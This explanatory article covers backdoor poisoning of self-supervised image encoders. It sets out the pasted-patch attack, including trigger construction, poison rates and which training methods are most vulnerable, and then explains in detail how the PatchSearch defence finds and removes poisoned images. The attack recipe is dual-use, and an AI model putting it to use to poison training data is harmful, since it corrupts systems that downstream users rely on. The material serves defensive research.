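# Searching image clusters for trigger patches to clean poisoned self-supervised training sets

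## Poisoned images in unlabelled training sets

Self-supervised learning trains a model on unlabelled data, using a task made from the data itself. In computer vision, the result is usually an encoder, a network that turns an image into a vector of numbers, which other people then use to build classifiers or search tools. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) call self-supervised models a dominant paradigm for visual representation learning in *The Platonic Defense*. Part of the appeal is that developers can download images from the web in bulk without paying anyone to label them, but this also means that nobody looks at most of the images.

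An attacker can tamper with an unlabelled training set by altering a few hundred pictures and publishing them where download scripts will pick them up. An encoder trained on the set behaves normally on ordinary images but causes an error chosen by the attacker whenever a picture contains a certain pattern. The hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, the pattern that activates it is the trigger, and the altered training pictures are poisoned images.

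One defence is to find the poisoned images and remove them. *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) proposed PatchSearch, which trains an encoder on the suspect data and sorts the images into clusters. It then searches the suspicious clusters for a small patch that pulls other images into the same cluster, and deletes the images that match before training afresh on the rest. A successor, PoisonCAM, follows the same general steps but locates the patch differently. Both methods depend on the trigger being a small patch in one place in the image.

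### Two crops of one picture

Contrastive learning is a form of self-supervised training that teaches an encoder to produce similar vectors, called embeddings, for two altered views of the same image, and usually dissimilar ones for different images. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) described a simple version called SimCLR in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*.

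SimCLR takes a photograph, say of a dog, and cuts two random rectangles out of it. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) lists settings in which each crop covers 8% to 100% of the picture and has an aspect ratio between 3/4 and 4/3. SimCLR then stretches both crops back to full size, shifts their colours at random and blurs them. One view may show the dog's head and the other the whole dog on a lawn. The encoder produces an embedding for each view, and training adjusts the encoder's weights to move these two embeddings closer together and the embeddings of other photographs further away.

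For a matching pair of views $i$ and $j$, the quantity that training tries to make small is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length 1, and $\tau$ is a constant. The vectors $z$ come from a small network that developers add on top of the encoder for training and then discard. The sum runs over every other view in the batch. A batch of $N$ photographs gives $2N$ views, so the loss compares each matching pair with $2(N-1)$ views of other photographs, or 16,382 at the largest batch size in the SimCLR experiments. The loss is low when a view resembles its partner much more than any other view.

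This procedure uses no labels such as "dog", but encoders trained this way still group visually similar images together, which makes them useful. They also learn to use any shortcut that solves the matching task. Two crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, and the SimCLR experiments showed that colour histograms alone are enough to tell photographs apart, which is why the random colour shifts matter so much. A coloured patch that looks the same in every crop seems to be another such shortcut.

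Self-supervised methods differ in which views they pull together or push apart. *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020) introduced BYOL, which pulls matching views together without pushing other views apart. MoCo v2 also pushes views of different images apart. MSF pulls a view towards its matching view and that view's nearest neighbours.

A developer typically uses an encoder by freezing it and training a linear classifier on its embeddings with a modest number of labelled images. The classifier multiplies an image's embedding by one weight vector per class and picks the class with the highest score. A SimCLR encoder used this way reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, matching a standard-size network trained with labels from the start. Because the classifier receives only the embedding, not the image, an attacker who can move a laptop's embedding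 into the region where Rottweiler embeddings lie can in effect make the classifier classify the laptop as a Rottweiler without changing any training labels.

### The pasted-patch attack

*Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor through the training images alone. The attacker picks a target category, such as Rottweiler, and a trigger, which is a small square of blurry colours. They paste the square at a random position on some Rottweiler pictures and put them on the web. Somebody else collects these pictures along with millions of others, trains an encoder on them, and fits a linear classifier using clean labelled data. The classifier then tends to label pictures of other things "Rottweiler" when they contain the same square. The attacker doesn't need access to the training run or knowledge of the architecture,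 optimiser or settings.

The poisoned pictures do show Rottweilers. In the best-known attacks on supervised classifiers, by contrast, the attacker pastes a patch on a picture of one thing and labels it as another. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls those attacks "dirty-label" and uses "clean-label" for attacks in which every poisoned image keeps a plausible label. An unlabelled training set has no labels to falsify, but if someone annotated the poisoned Rottweilers, the labels would be correct, which causes trouble for some older defences.

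Most of the experiments, and most later work on PatchSearch, use ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes. It has about 127,000 training images, roughly 1,300 per class, and 5,000 test images, 50 per class. Saha and colleagues made each trigger by enlarging a random 4×4 grid of colours to 50×50 pixels, about 5% of the picture's area. They pasted it on half of the images in the target category, about 650, which gives a poison rate of 0.5% of the whole training set. (An earlier version of the paper gives the rate as a share of the target category, so its "0.50" refers to the same 650 images.) They repeated the experiment with ten pairs of target and trigger, with targets including tabby cat and gas mask.

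Four measures describe the outcome. Accuracy on clean images shows whether the backdoor has stayed hidden. Patched accuracy is accuracy on the test images with the trigger pasted on them. False positives are images from other classes that the classifier assigns to the target class. The 99 other classes have 50 test images each, so the maximum is 4,950, and the attack success rate is the percentage of these images that are false positives. The baseline for comparison is the 20 or 30 or so false positives that a classifier produces even on a perfectly clean encoder.

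Saha and colleagues attacked six training methods. MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF all train a network to represent two views of an image similarly. Jigsaw trains a network to work out the arrangement of shuffled tiles, RotNet to work out how far a picture has been rotated, and MAE (masked autoencoder) to fill in hidden parts of an image. The table gives averages over the ten pairs, using linear classifiers trained on 1% of the labelled data. For MAE, which does poorly with a linear classifier on so few labels, they fine-tuned the whole network instead. The success rates in the last column are the counts divided by 4,950.

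| Training method | Accuracy on clean images (clean encoder) | False positives on patched images (clean encoder) | False positives on patched images (backdoored encoder) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 60.0% | 15 | 1,442 | 29.1% |
| MSF | 59.0% | 13 | 830 | 16.8% |
| MoCo v2 | 49.9% | 23 | 461 | 9.3% |
| MAE | 64.2% | 13 | 82 | 1.7% |
| RotNet | 20.3% | 49 | 63 | 1.3% |
| Jigsaw | 19.2% | 47 | 58 | 1.2% |

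Accuracy on clean images did not reveal the backdoor. The backdoored MoCo v2 encoder scored 50.1% on these images, against 49.9% for the clean one, and BYOL scored slightly higher when trained on poisoned data than on clean data. On patched images, the backdoored BYOL encoder's accuracy dropped to 38.9%, while a clean encoder scored 53.2% with the same patches.

False-positive counts varied widely around these averages. With BYOL they ran from 289 for vacuum cleaner to 3,682 for gas mask, and with MoCo v2 from 96 for pickup truck to 1,480 for tabby cat. MSF with the Rottweiler trigger produced only 14 false positives, about as many as a clean encoder, yet patched accuracy fell from 53.9% to 38.8% because the patch sent pictures to classes other than the target. An experiment on the full ImageNet suggests that such pictures may go to classes similar to the target. When the attackers poisoned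 every Rottweiler picture, 0.1% of the data, false positives for Rottweiler rose from 52 to 1,013, and Doberman, Staffordshire bullterrier and two other dog breeds also collected large numbers of patched images. The false-positive count can therefore understate the damage, so it helps to check patched accuracy as well.

Training the classifier on 10% of the labels instead of 1% did not help the victim. Average false positives rose for all three methods that pull views together, reaching 1,872 for BYOL. The number of poisoned images matters more. When Saha and colleagues poisoned the whole category (a 1% rate), average false positives for MoCo v2 rose to 1,683. At a rate of 0.05%, or about 64 images, they were almost the same as for a clean encoder.

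### Why the patch sticks to the category

In an earlier version of the paper, Saha and colleagues attributed the attack to cropping, an explanation their own later test contradicted. They had proposed that when one crop of a poisoned picture contains the patch and the other contains only dog, pulling the two embeddings together should teach the encoder to associate the patch with dogs. For the final version, they trained MoCo v2 so that one view always came from the patched picture and the other from the unpatched original. This should have been ideal for the attack if mismatched crops drove it, but it produced only 52 false positives, compared with 461 for the ordinary attack.

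The replacement explanation is that the patch is very easy to recognise. Dogs vary in pose, colour and background, while the patch looks nearly identical every time, so when both views contain it, detecting the patch is an easy way to match them. Because the patch appears only on Rottweilers, the encoder learns to associate it with them, and the signal from the patch is strong enough that the encoder represents a laptop with the patch as if it were a Rottweiler.

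This is still a hypothesis, though some of the evidence fits it well. In one experiment, Saha and colleagues pasted the patch on 5% of all training images, about 6,500, chosen at random from every category. This lowered accuracy on patched images by about five points, roughly the same drop that MoCo v2 showed when the usual 650 patched images all came from one category. A patch spread across many categories apparently doesn't become strongly associated with any of them.

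The attack also fails on Jigsaw and RotNet, which never pull two views together. This suggests that the attack depends on that step, but the evidence is weak. Classifiers built on those encoders reach only 20% accuracy, so the attack may fail because the features barely separate the categories and the patch cannot become associated with one of them. MAE is a better comparison because it is accurate and still resisted the attack. But MAE also had a different architecture and was fully fine-tuned, and Saha and colleagues leave open which of the differences protected it.

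They also used t-SNE, a method that tries to keep near neighbours close together, to plot the embeddings of 500 clean test images from ten categories and 50 patched ones in two dimensions. The patched images were scattered across the plot for a clean encoder but gathered beside the target category for a backdoored one. In the BYOL and MSF plots, the patched images formed their own cluster there.

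PatchSearch starts from this finding, which Tejankar and colleagues interpret as showing that poisoned images lie close to each other in embedding space. This is an inference, because the plots contain patched test images but no poisoned training images. It is a small inference, since both kinds of image carry the same patch and the poisoned ones also show the target category. The plots cannot show whether poisoned images lie apart from clean images of that category, which would help a filter find them.

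### The defender's position

Tejankar and colleagues assume that the defender has the whole training set and can train encoders on it. The defender does not know what the trigger looks like, which category the attacker chose, or even whether there was an attack. The defender also has no labels and no trusted data, meaning images verified as free of poison. The lack of trusted data rules out the defence that Saha and colleagues had proposed, which uses clean images to distil the backdoored encoder into a new one. Tejankar and colleagues argue that clean images are hard to obtain at the necessary scale and may introduce biases.

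*The Platonic Defense* instead assumes a user who has received a finished encoder and has never seen the training data. This user cannot filter that data and has to catch triggers as they arrive in new inputs.

*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) reports that most methods for detecting backdoors assume supervised training and have proved ineffective on self-supervised encoders. Activation Clustering, for example, depends on labels. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for supervised classifiers whose training data might contain poisoned images, such as stop signs with a sticker on them and the label "speed limit". The method trains the classifier on the suspect data and records the activity of its last hidden layer for every training image. It then splits the images in each labelled class into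 two groups.

The split is based on the idea that a network gives a stickered stop sign and a genuine speed limit sign the same label for different reasons, and that this difference shows up inside the network. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the two groups usually held about 15% and 85% of the images. Clean classes split more evenly, never beyond 70 to 30. The method separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy on handwritten digits and without error on traffic signs.

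Tejankar and colleagues set aside the method of splitting each class in two and testing for imbalance, because an unlabelled training set has no classes to split. Even if the ImageNet-100 training set were labelled, the test would still do badly against the pasted-patch attack, because the attacker poisons half of the target category. A perfect separation would produce two groups of about 650 pictures each, and under this test an even split indicates a clean class. At a 1% poison rate, every picture in the category has the patch, so there are no clean pictures to separate from the poisoned ones.

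Activation Clustering can also test a group of images by retraining the classifier without them and then using the new classifier to label them. Mislabelled stop signs are classified as stop signs, which contradicts their labels and reveals the poisoning. But a Rottweiler with a patch on it would most likely be classified as a Rottweiler, which matches its label, so it would pass the test.

The underlying observation, that poisoned images tend to sit together, does carry over. It is hard to use, though, when only one image in two hundred is poisoned and nobody knows which part of the embedding space to search. Recall is the share of the poisoned images that a filter removes, and precision is the share of the removed images that were poisoned. When poisoned images are this rare, even a low rate of false positives greatly reduces precision. A filter that caught all 650 poisoned images but wrongly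 flagged 1% of the clean ones would also remove about 1,260 clean images, and its precision would be 34%.

Low precision is not necessarily a serious problem, since 1,260 images are only about 1% of 127,000. Low recall is worse because the missed images can keep the attack working. Judging by the MoCo v2 figures, the attack fades out when about 64 poisoned images remain, so a filter would have to find about 90% of 650 poisoned images to stop it. The required recall may well be higher for BYOL, where the same number of poisoned images does three times the damage.

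### k-means and Grad-CAM

k-means is a standard way to sort points into groups without labels. The user fixes the number of groups, $k$, in advance, and the algorithm begins with $k$ centres, often placed at random. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the points assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. Neither step can increase the total squared distance between the points and their centres, though a bad start can leave the algorithm stuck with a poor grouping. It returns $k$ groups whether or not the data contain any. Activation Clustering uses it with $k=2$, and it cuts a clean class in two just as readily as a poisoned one, which is why that method needs a further test to decide whether a group is suspicious. Distances also become less informative in spaces with very many dimensions, so Chen and colleagues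 compressed each image's activations to ten numbers before clustering. A centre is itself a vector in the same space as the points, and the similarity between an image's embedding and a centre can therefore play the part that a class score plays in a classifier.

Grad-CAM is a method that uses gradients to map which parts of an image drove a model's output. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, developed it for convolutional networks, whose later layers produce a stack of feature maps, each a coarse grid that records where in the image some feature occurs. Write $A^k$ for the $k$-th map and $y$ for the score to explain, for example the score for "dog". The method first works out how strongly the score responds to each map, by averaging the gradient over the $Z$ cells of the grid:

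$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the maps with these weights and sets negative values to zero, because only regions that raise the score are of interest:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The result is a heatmap, which takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass per image to compute. The method can use any score that has a gradient, not just a class score. Similarity to a k-means centre qualifies, so the method can run on an encoder trained without labels. However, the heatmap is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it has 14×14 cells, so on an image 224 pixels wide each cell is 16 pixels wide and a 50-pixel trigger spans about three cells.

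## How PatchSearch finds and removes poisoned images

PatchSearch identifies a trigger by its effect on other images. Pasting a trigger on unrelated photographs should move them all to the same region of the embedding space, and few patches from ordinary pictures can do this. Tejankar and colleagues use this test to find only a handful of triggers, then train a small classifier to find all the remaining images that contain the same patch.

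### Forerunners with labels

The cut-and-paste test comes from *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018), a defence for deployed image classifiers. SentiNet runs Grad-CAM on each incoming picture for the predicted class and keeps the region where the heatmap exceeds 15% of its peak. This region can include harmless objects, such as the face in a face-recognition picture, so SentiNet also computes heatmaps for other plausible classes and subtracts them. It pastes what remains on 100 clean test images and counts how many the classifier now assigns to the class it gave the incoming picture.

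A large region can change a prediction by hiding the subject of the photograph, so SentiNet repeats the pasting with random noise in place of the region's content and records the classifier's confidence. A malicious patch changes many predictions, while noise of the same shape leaves the classifier fairly confident. SentiNet compares the number of changed predictions and the confidence under noise with a curve fitted to clean images, and flags any image that falls well outside it. It caught 99% of successful attacks on a face-recognition network but only 85% on a road-sign detector. Chou and colleagues think the detector's coarser heatmaps explain the difference.

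*Februus*, by Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), also uses Grad-CAM to locate the trigger but has no pasting test. It cuts the most influential region out of every incoming picture, whether or not it contains a trigger, and a generative network fills the hole. Leaving the hole unfilled lowered accuracy by up to 10%. The classifier then receives the repaired picture. On four image collections, this reduced attack success from 100% to 0.25% or less.

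SentiNet and Februus both protect a trained supervised classifier, processing one image at a time. Both use Grad-CAM, which needs the classifier's class scores. SentiNet also needs clean test images, and Februus needs clean images to train its repair network. PatchSearch applies the same ideas to the training set, without class scores or images known to be clean.

### An encoder that has learned the backdoor

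PatchSearch first trains an encoder on the whole suspect set, including the poisoned images. The poison is needed because a trigger pasted onto other images moves them into its cluster only if the encoder has learned to respond to it. An encoder trained on clean data would treat the trigger like any other coloured square.

Embeddings from a network pretrained on other data would be convenient for clustering, but they would not reveal a trigger that was absent from that data, which makes them unsuitable for PatchSearch. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes how the developers of the image encoder DINOv2 used such embeddings to assemble its training set. They embedded about 1.2 billion web images and grouped them with k-means.

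The encoder used for the search can differ from the developer's final encoder, and it helps to pick one that is easy to backdoor. Tejankar and colleagues report that with ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, trained by MoCo v2, only about half of the 20 top-ranked images were poisoned, even though the backdoor caused about 700 false positives on average. They solved this by searching with ViT-B, a larger transformer trained by a later version of MoCo, and then training the MoCo v2 encoder on the filtered data. They also kept i-CutMix out of the search stage. This augmentation pastes pieces of one training image onto another, which weakens backdoors and so makes them harder to find.

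The search encoder doesn't need to be fully trained either. Tejankar and colleagues measured a BYOL encoder every 20 epochs (passes through the data). With Rottweiler as the target, patched test images produced 73 false positives after 20 epochs, 3,145 after 60 and 1,927 when training ended at 200. With ambulance as the target, the backdoor developed later, with 285 false positives after 60 epochs and 1,042 after 100. A defender doesn't know the target, so stopping at 60 epochs would be risky, and these two cases suggest that 100 would be safer.

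### Cluster centres in place of classes

PatchSearch next embeds every training image and runs k-means with $l = 1{,}000$ clusters. On ImageNet-100 this gives an average of 127 images per cluster and about ten clusters per class. The 650 poisoned images would fill about five average-sized clusters if they were grouped separately from the clean images.

The clusters stand in for the missing classes, and their centres serve as classifier weights. The score of image $x$ for cluster $j$ is the cosine similarity between the image's embedding $f(x)$ and the centre $c_j$:

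$$s_j(x) = \frac{f(x)\cdot c_j}{\|f(x)\|\,\|c_j\|}$$

For each image $x_i$ it examines, PatchSearch runs Grad-CAM on the score for the image's own cluster, $y_i$. The heatmap shows which parts of the image brought it closer to the centre of that cluster. In a cluster full of patched Rottweiler images, the heatmap should peak on the patch.

PatchSearch then cuts out the $w \times w$ window that contains the highest heatmap values as the candidate trigger, $t_i$. Every image yields one, and in a clean image it might show an ear or a wheel. The default is $w = 60$ pixels, about 7% of the area of a 224×224 image. This leaves ten pixels to spare around a 50-pixel trigger, less than one cell of a 14×14 heatmap, so the window may well clip an edge of the trigger.

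### The poison score

To tell triggers from ordinary features such as ears and wheels, PatchSearch pastes each candidate patch onto a fixed set of 1,000 training images, called the flip test set, and checks which images change cluster. The set contains the images closest to each cluster centre, about one per cluster with the default settings. These images are much harder to move to another cluster than images near a border, which might switch at the slightest disturbance and give harmless patches high scores.

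The flip test set may contain poisoned images, so the defender needs no trusted data. A poisoned image already in the cluster being tested cannot move there, so it adds nothing to the count. This lowers the count only slightly, because the flip test set has only about one image per cluster.

The poison score of $x_i$ is the number of flip test images that move into its cluster:

$$\mathrm{score}(x_i) = \sum_{x \in X^f} \mathbf{1}\big[\,y(x) \neq y_i \ \text{ and } \ y(x \oplus t_i) = y_i\,\big]$$

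Here $X^f$ is the flip test set, $y(x)$ is the cluster of image $x$, and $x \oplus t_i$ is $x$ with the candidate trigger pasted on it. The bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a poisoned Rottweiler picture lies in cluster 412. Its heatmap peaks on the coloured square, and the window captures nearly all of the square. Of the 1,000 flip test images, one is already in cluster 412, and 430 others move there when PatchSearch pastes the window on them. Another 150 move to four nearby clusters that also hold patched Rottweilers, and 60 go elsewhere because the square hides their subject. The score is 430. It excludes the 150 images even though the trigger moved them too, so a trigger scores lower when the poisoned images are split between several clusters.

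A clean laptop picture in cluster 77 might have a heatmap that peaks on the keyboard. Pasting a piece of the keyboard on the flip test images makes 70 of them change cluster, mostly because it covers something important. They scatter across clusters, and three happen to land in cluster 77, so the score is 3.

SentiNet repeats its test with noise, but PatchSearch has no equivalent step. It probably has less need for one, because its window is small and fixed in size, and an image whose subject is covered is unlikely to end up in one particular cluster out of 1,000. PatchSearch also uses the scores only to rank images, so it needs no threshold between innocent and malicious ones.

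Some ordinary objects also get high scores, so a high score does not prove an attack. Tejankar and colleagues ran the same scoring on a clean encoder to find out which harmless patches score highly.

The number of flip test images PatchSearch needs depends on the target. In a test on ViT-B, Tejankar and colleagues measured what share of the 20 top-ranked images were poisoned. For Rottweiler, the share was 55% with 10 flip test images and 100% with 32. For ambulance, it was 5% with 10 and levelled off at 80% with 316 or more. The default of 1,000 therefore leaves some margin.

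### Searching a few thousand images

Scoring one image takes 1,000 passes through the encoder, one for each flip test image, plus the Grad-CAM computation. Scoring all 127,000 training images would take 127 million passes. By comparison, training an encoder for 200 epochs with two views per image involves about 51 million views, although each view also needs a backward pass to compute gradients. Nearly all of the scoring would be wasted, because only one image in 200 is poisoned.

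PatchSearch uses the clusters to choose which images to score. In the first round, it scores two random images from every cluster. A cluster's score is the highest among its scored images, and PatchSearch drops the 25% of clusters with the lowest scores. It repeats this with the remaining clusters until none are left. Because PatchSearch uses the highest score rather than the average, one poisoned image is enough to keep a cluster in the search.

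The number of images to score shrinks by a quarter each round:

$$2{,}000 + 1{,}500 + 1{,}125 + \dots \approx \frac{2 \times 1{,}000}{0.25} = 8{,}000$$

This is about 6% of the training set. With $l$ clusters, $s$ images scored per cluster in each round and a fraction $r$ of the clusters dropped per round, PatchSearch scores about $ls/r$ images in total, as long as no cluster runs out. The search takes about 24 rounds with the default settings, so PatchSearch scores about 50 images from each of the clusters that remain longest and only two from each cluster it drops first.

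The search can discard a poisoned cluster by chance. If half of a cluster's images are poisoned, two random picks both miss the poison a quarter of the time. The search then scores the cluster only on clean images, which leaves it perhaps a one-in-four chance of falling in the bottom quarter, so the risk of losing it in the first round is about 6%. If only a tenth of the images are poisoned, the risk rises to about 20%, and it recurs in later rounds until a pick hits a poisoned image. Losing one such cluster does little harm if others remain, because the search only has to find a few good patches.

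Tejankar and colleagues varied the search settings on ViT-B with ambulance as the target. The table shows some of their results, with the default settings in the sixth row.

| Clusters | Images scored per cluster and round | Clusters dropped per round | Share of training set scored | Poisoned images among the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 25% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 100 | 4 | 17% | 1.9% | 80% |
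| 100 | 8 | 17% | 3.9% | 0% |
| 100 | 10 | 25% | 3.3% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 52% | 3.0% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 25% | 6.4% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 17% | 9.4% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 90% | 7.0% | 100% |

With 100 clusters, the results were erratic. When the number of images drawn from each cluster doubled from four to eight, the result fell from 80% to 0%, which suggests that it depended heavily on which images PatchSearch happened to draw. With this many clusters, each holds about 1,270 images, so even if all 650 poisoned images were in one cluster, they would make up only about half of it.

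The setting in the last row takes about as much computation as the default but does almost all of it in the first round, picking eight images from each cluster instead of two. It found 20 poisoned images out of 20, compared with 16 for the default. This result covers only one target category and one encoder, but it fits the arithmetic above, since eight picks are much less likely than two to miss the poison in a mixed cluster.

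PatchSearch took an hour and a half with ViT-B on four graphics cards, while training the encoder took about 16 hours. If scoring takes up most of that hour and a half, scoring the whole training set would take about a day.

### Choosing the window size

The defender doesn't know how large the trigger is, and a badly chosen window size $w$ can ruin the search. A window much smaller than the trigger captures only a fragment of it, which may have little effect on other images. A window that is far too large covers most of a flip test image (80% at $w = 200$), which then becomes nearly a copy of the source image and moves to its cluster whether or not there is a trigger.

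In both cases poisoned and clean images get similar scores. When the window fits tightly around the trigger, a few images should score far above the rest. Tejankar and colleagues therefore suggest trying several values of $w$ and keeping the one with the highest relative standard deviation, which is the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the poison scores divided by their mean $\mu$:

$$\mathrm{RSD} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

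Dividing by the mean is necessary because larger windows produce higher scores for all images. As another invented example, suppose that 10 of 100 scored images are poisoned. With a good window, the poisoned images score 400 and the others score 4, so the RSD is 2.7. With a huge window, the poisoned images score 990 and the others score 900, so the RSD is 0.03.

Tejankar and colleagues tried window sizes $w$ from 10 to 200 pixels against a 50-pixel trigger. The search was most accurate with $w$ near 50, and in every case they plotted, the window with the highest RSD was also the most accurate. When they enlarged the trigger to 75 and 100 pixels, choosing $w$ again by highest RSD kept the defence working. Each window size tried requires a new search, but the same encoder and clusters can be reused.

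In principle, the rule is unreliable when almost all scores are zero, because the mean is so small that the ratio becomes erratic. If five images out of 100 score 1 and the rest score 0, the RSD is 4.4, higher than for the good window in the example. This did not cause problems in the published tests, but a defender should check that the winning window produces some high scores.

### From twenty patches to a filter

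The search ranks about 8,000 images, and PatchSearch keeps the candidate triggers from the top 20. Deleting the highest-ranked images would not be enough, because the search leaves most of the training set unscored. When Tejankar and colleagues scored every image, the ranking separated poisoned from clean images poorly in some cases, and removing most of the poisoned images meant deleting a large number of clean ones. One likely reason is that a poisoned image gets a low score whenever Grad-CAM puts the window in the wrong place.

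PatchSearch therefore trains a poison classifier to recognise the 20 patches wherever they appear. It copies each training image, picks one of the patches at random, resizes the patch to between 20 and 80 pixels a side and pastes it at a random position on the copy. The copies are the positive examples and the original images are the negative examples. Every kind of scene appears both with and without a patch, so the classifier has to learn what the patches look like and cannot rely on recognising Rottweilers.

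The limit of 20 keeps the share of clean images among the examples low. With ViT-B at a poison rate of 0.5%, 96.5% of the top 20 images were poisoned, compared with 73.5% of the top 100.

Some of the negative examples have the wrong label, because the original images include all the poisoned ones. At a poison rate of 0.5%, this affects one negative example in 200. PatchSearch reduces the problem by leaving the top-scored 10% out of the training data. It also uses MoCo v2's strong augmentations and a slimmed-down ResNet-18, and it stops training early, before the network can memorise the mislabelled images.

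Deciding when to stop training normally takes a validation set with reliable labels, which the defender doesn't have. PatchSearch instead holds out the top 20 images in its ranking, which it treats as poisoned, and the bottom 20, which it treats as clean. Every 20 steps, it computes the F1 score on these images, $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. Training stops when the score has not changed for ten checks in a row, or after 2,000 steps at the latest. At 32 images per step, that is at most 64,000 images, well short of a full pass through the data.

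The substitute is useful because it tests whether a classifier trained on images with pasted patches also recognises the attacker's original poisoned images. But it is not an independent check, because the same 20 images supply the patches for training. If the search picked the wrong images, the classifier can learn the wrong pattern and still get a high F1 score.

PatchSearch trains five such classifiers and averages their predictions to make the results more stable. It then runs them on the whole training set and deletes every image they classify as poisoned. This removes about 98% of the poisoned images, and somewhat more than half of the deleted images are poisoned. The developer trains the final encoder from scratch on the remaining images, using any architecture and self-supervised method, and can now turn on i-CutMix.

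PatchSearch does not determine whether an attack has taken place. If the training set is unpoisoned, the top 20 patches will be harmless but influential, and the classifier will learn to find them and needlessly delete some clean images. However, a person can look through 20 patches in a minute and would easily notice the same coloured square in nearly all of them. Tejankar and colleagues count this as an advantage over defences that suppress a backdoor without identifying the poisoned images, since a developer may want to trace where those images came from.

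### What the search takes for granted

PatchSearch can only find a backdoor that the search encoder has learned. It misses very weak attacks, but many of these would do little damage anyway. Attacks of intermediate strength are more of a problem. With MoCo v2, for example, the backdoor was strong enough to cause hundreds of errors but too weak for a reliable search. Searching with a more vulnerable encoder solved that problem for pasted patches, but it would not help against a trigger that affects the final encoder and not the search encoder.

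The search also relies on poisoned images sharing clusters, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) compared networks trained on poisoned data with and without labels. The poisoned images formed their own cluster when the network was trained with labels, but lay close to clean images of their true class when it was trained without them. One attack in that comparison puts the trigger on mislabelled images, which may come from many classes and would then be scattered over many clusters. Saha and colleagues found that a patch spread over many categories does not become strongly associated with any of them, which makes this scattering less of a concern. In the pasted-patch attack, the true class is the target category, so even poisoned images that stay near their true class end up in a limited number of clusters.

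Poisoned images may share clusters with clean ones. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022) reports that triggered images and clean images of the target class were thoroughly mixed in the embedding space of a self-supervised encoder, but separated in that of a supervised network. PatchSearch tolerates some mixing because a single poisoned image can raise the score of a whole cluster. When poisoned images make up a smaller share of each cluster, PatchSearch has to sample more images per cluster to find any.

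Finally, PatchSearch needs the trigger to work from within one small window, and it needs Grad-CAM to find that window. Tejankar and colleagues explicitly assume that the trigger is a patch smaller than the objects of interest. In *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*, Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023) doubt that Grad-CAM can find the window, and their method, PoisonCAM, locates the patch without it. Occasional misses do little harm, since 20 good windows are enough to train the classifier. But if the trigger is a faint pattern across the whole image, any window contains only a fragment of it, and pasting that fragment on other images may not move them to another cluster.

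## PatchSearch tested on pasted patches in ImageNet-100

Tejankar and colleagues tested PatchSearch on the pasted-patch attack, using the same ten pairs of trigger and target category as Saha and colleagues. They focused on patches because they consider these more practical for an attacker than changes spread over a whole image. The 50-pixel triggers could appear anywhere except the outer quarter of the image on each side.

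They attacked a ViT-B trained with MoCo v3, a ResNet-18 trained with MoCo v2 and a ResNet-18 trained with BYOL. The poison rate was 0.5%, and for ViT-B they also tested 1%. To measure the damage, they fitted a linear classifier on 1% of the labelled images, repeated this five times with different random seeds, and averaged over the runs and the ten categories. A single clean encoder of each kind served as the baseline for all ten categories, so accuracy gaps of about a point may be due to chance differences between training runs.

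### Images caught and images lost

The poison classifier found nearly all the poisoned images, but it also flagged hundreds of clean ones. The table gives averages over the ten categories. The last column is estimated from the recall and the number of poisoned images in the training set (650 or 1,300).

| Encoder and poison rate | Poisoned images among the top 20 | Recall | Precision | Images deleted | Clean images among them |
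|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, BYOL, 0.5% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 58.8% | 1,115 | about 480 |
| ViT-B, MoCo v3, 0.5% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 48.3% | 1,567 | about 925 |
| ViT-B, MoCo v3, 1.0% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 59.5% | 2,368 | about 1,080 |

With ViT-B at a 0.5% poison rate, the filter deleted 1,567 images, including about 642 of the 650 poisoned ones. The other 925 or so were clean and made up 0.7% of the clean images in the training set.

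Dividing these average counts gives a precision of 41%, lower than the published 48.3%. The published figure is the average of ten precisions, so every category counts equally, while dividing the average counts gives more weight to categories where the filter deleted more images. A gap this large means that the number of deletions varied widely, and the filter probably removed well over a thousand clean images for some targets.

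Eight missed images should do no harm, since the attack on MoCo v2 already loses its effect at about 64 poisoned images.

### The retrained encoders

After filtering, Tejankar and colleagues trained new encoders from scratch on the remaining images. These behaved almost like encoders trained on images without the trigger.

| Encoder and poison rate | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, PatchSearch | Patched accuracy, no defence | Patched accuracy, PatchSearch | Patched accuracy, clean encoder |
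|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, MoCo v3, 0.5% | 34.5% | 0.8% | 46.9% | 64.5% | 64.6% |
| ViT-B, MoCo v3, 1.0% | 51.2% | 1.5% | 37.7% | 63.7% | 64.7% |
| ResNet-18, MoCo v2, 0.5% | 14.2% | 0.8% | 40.9% | 46.3% | 46.5% |
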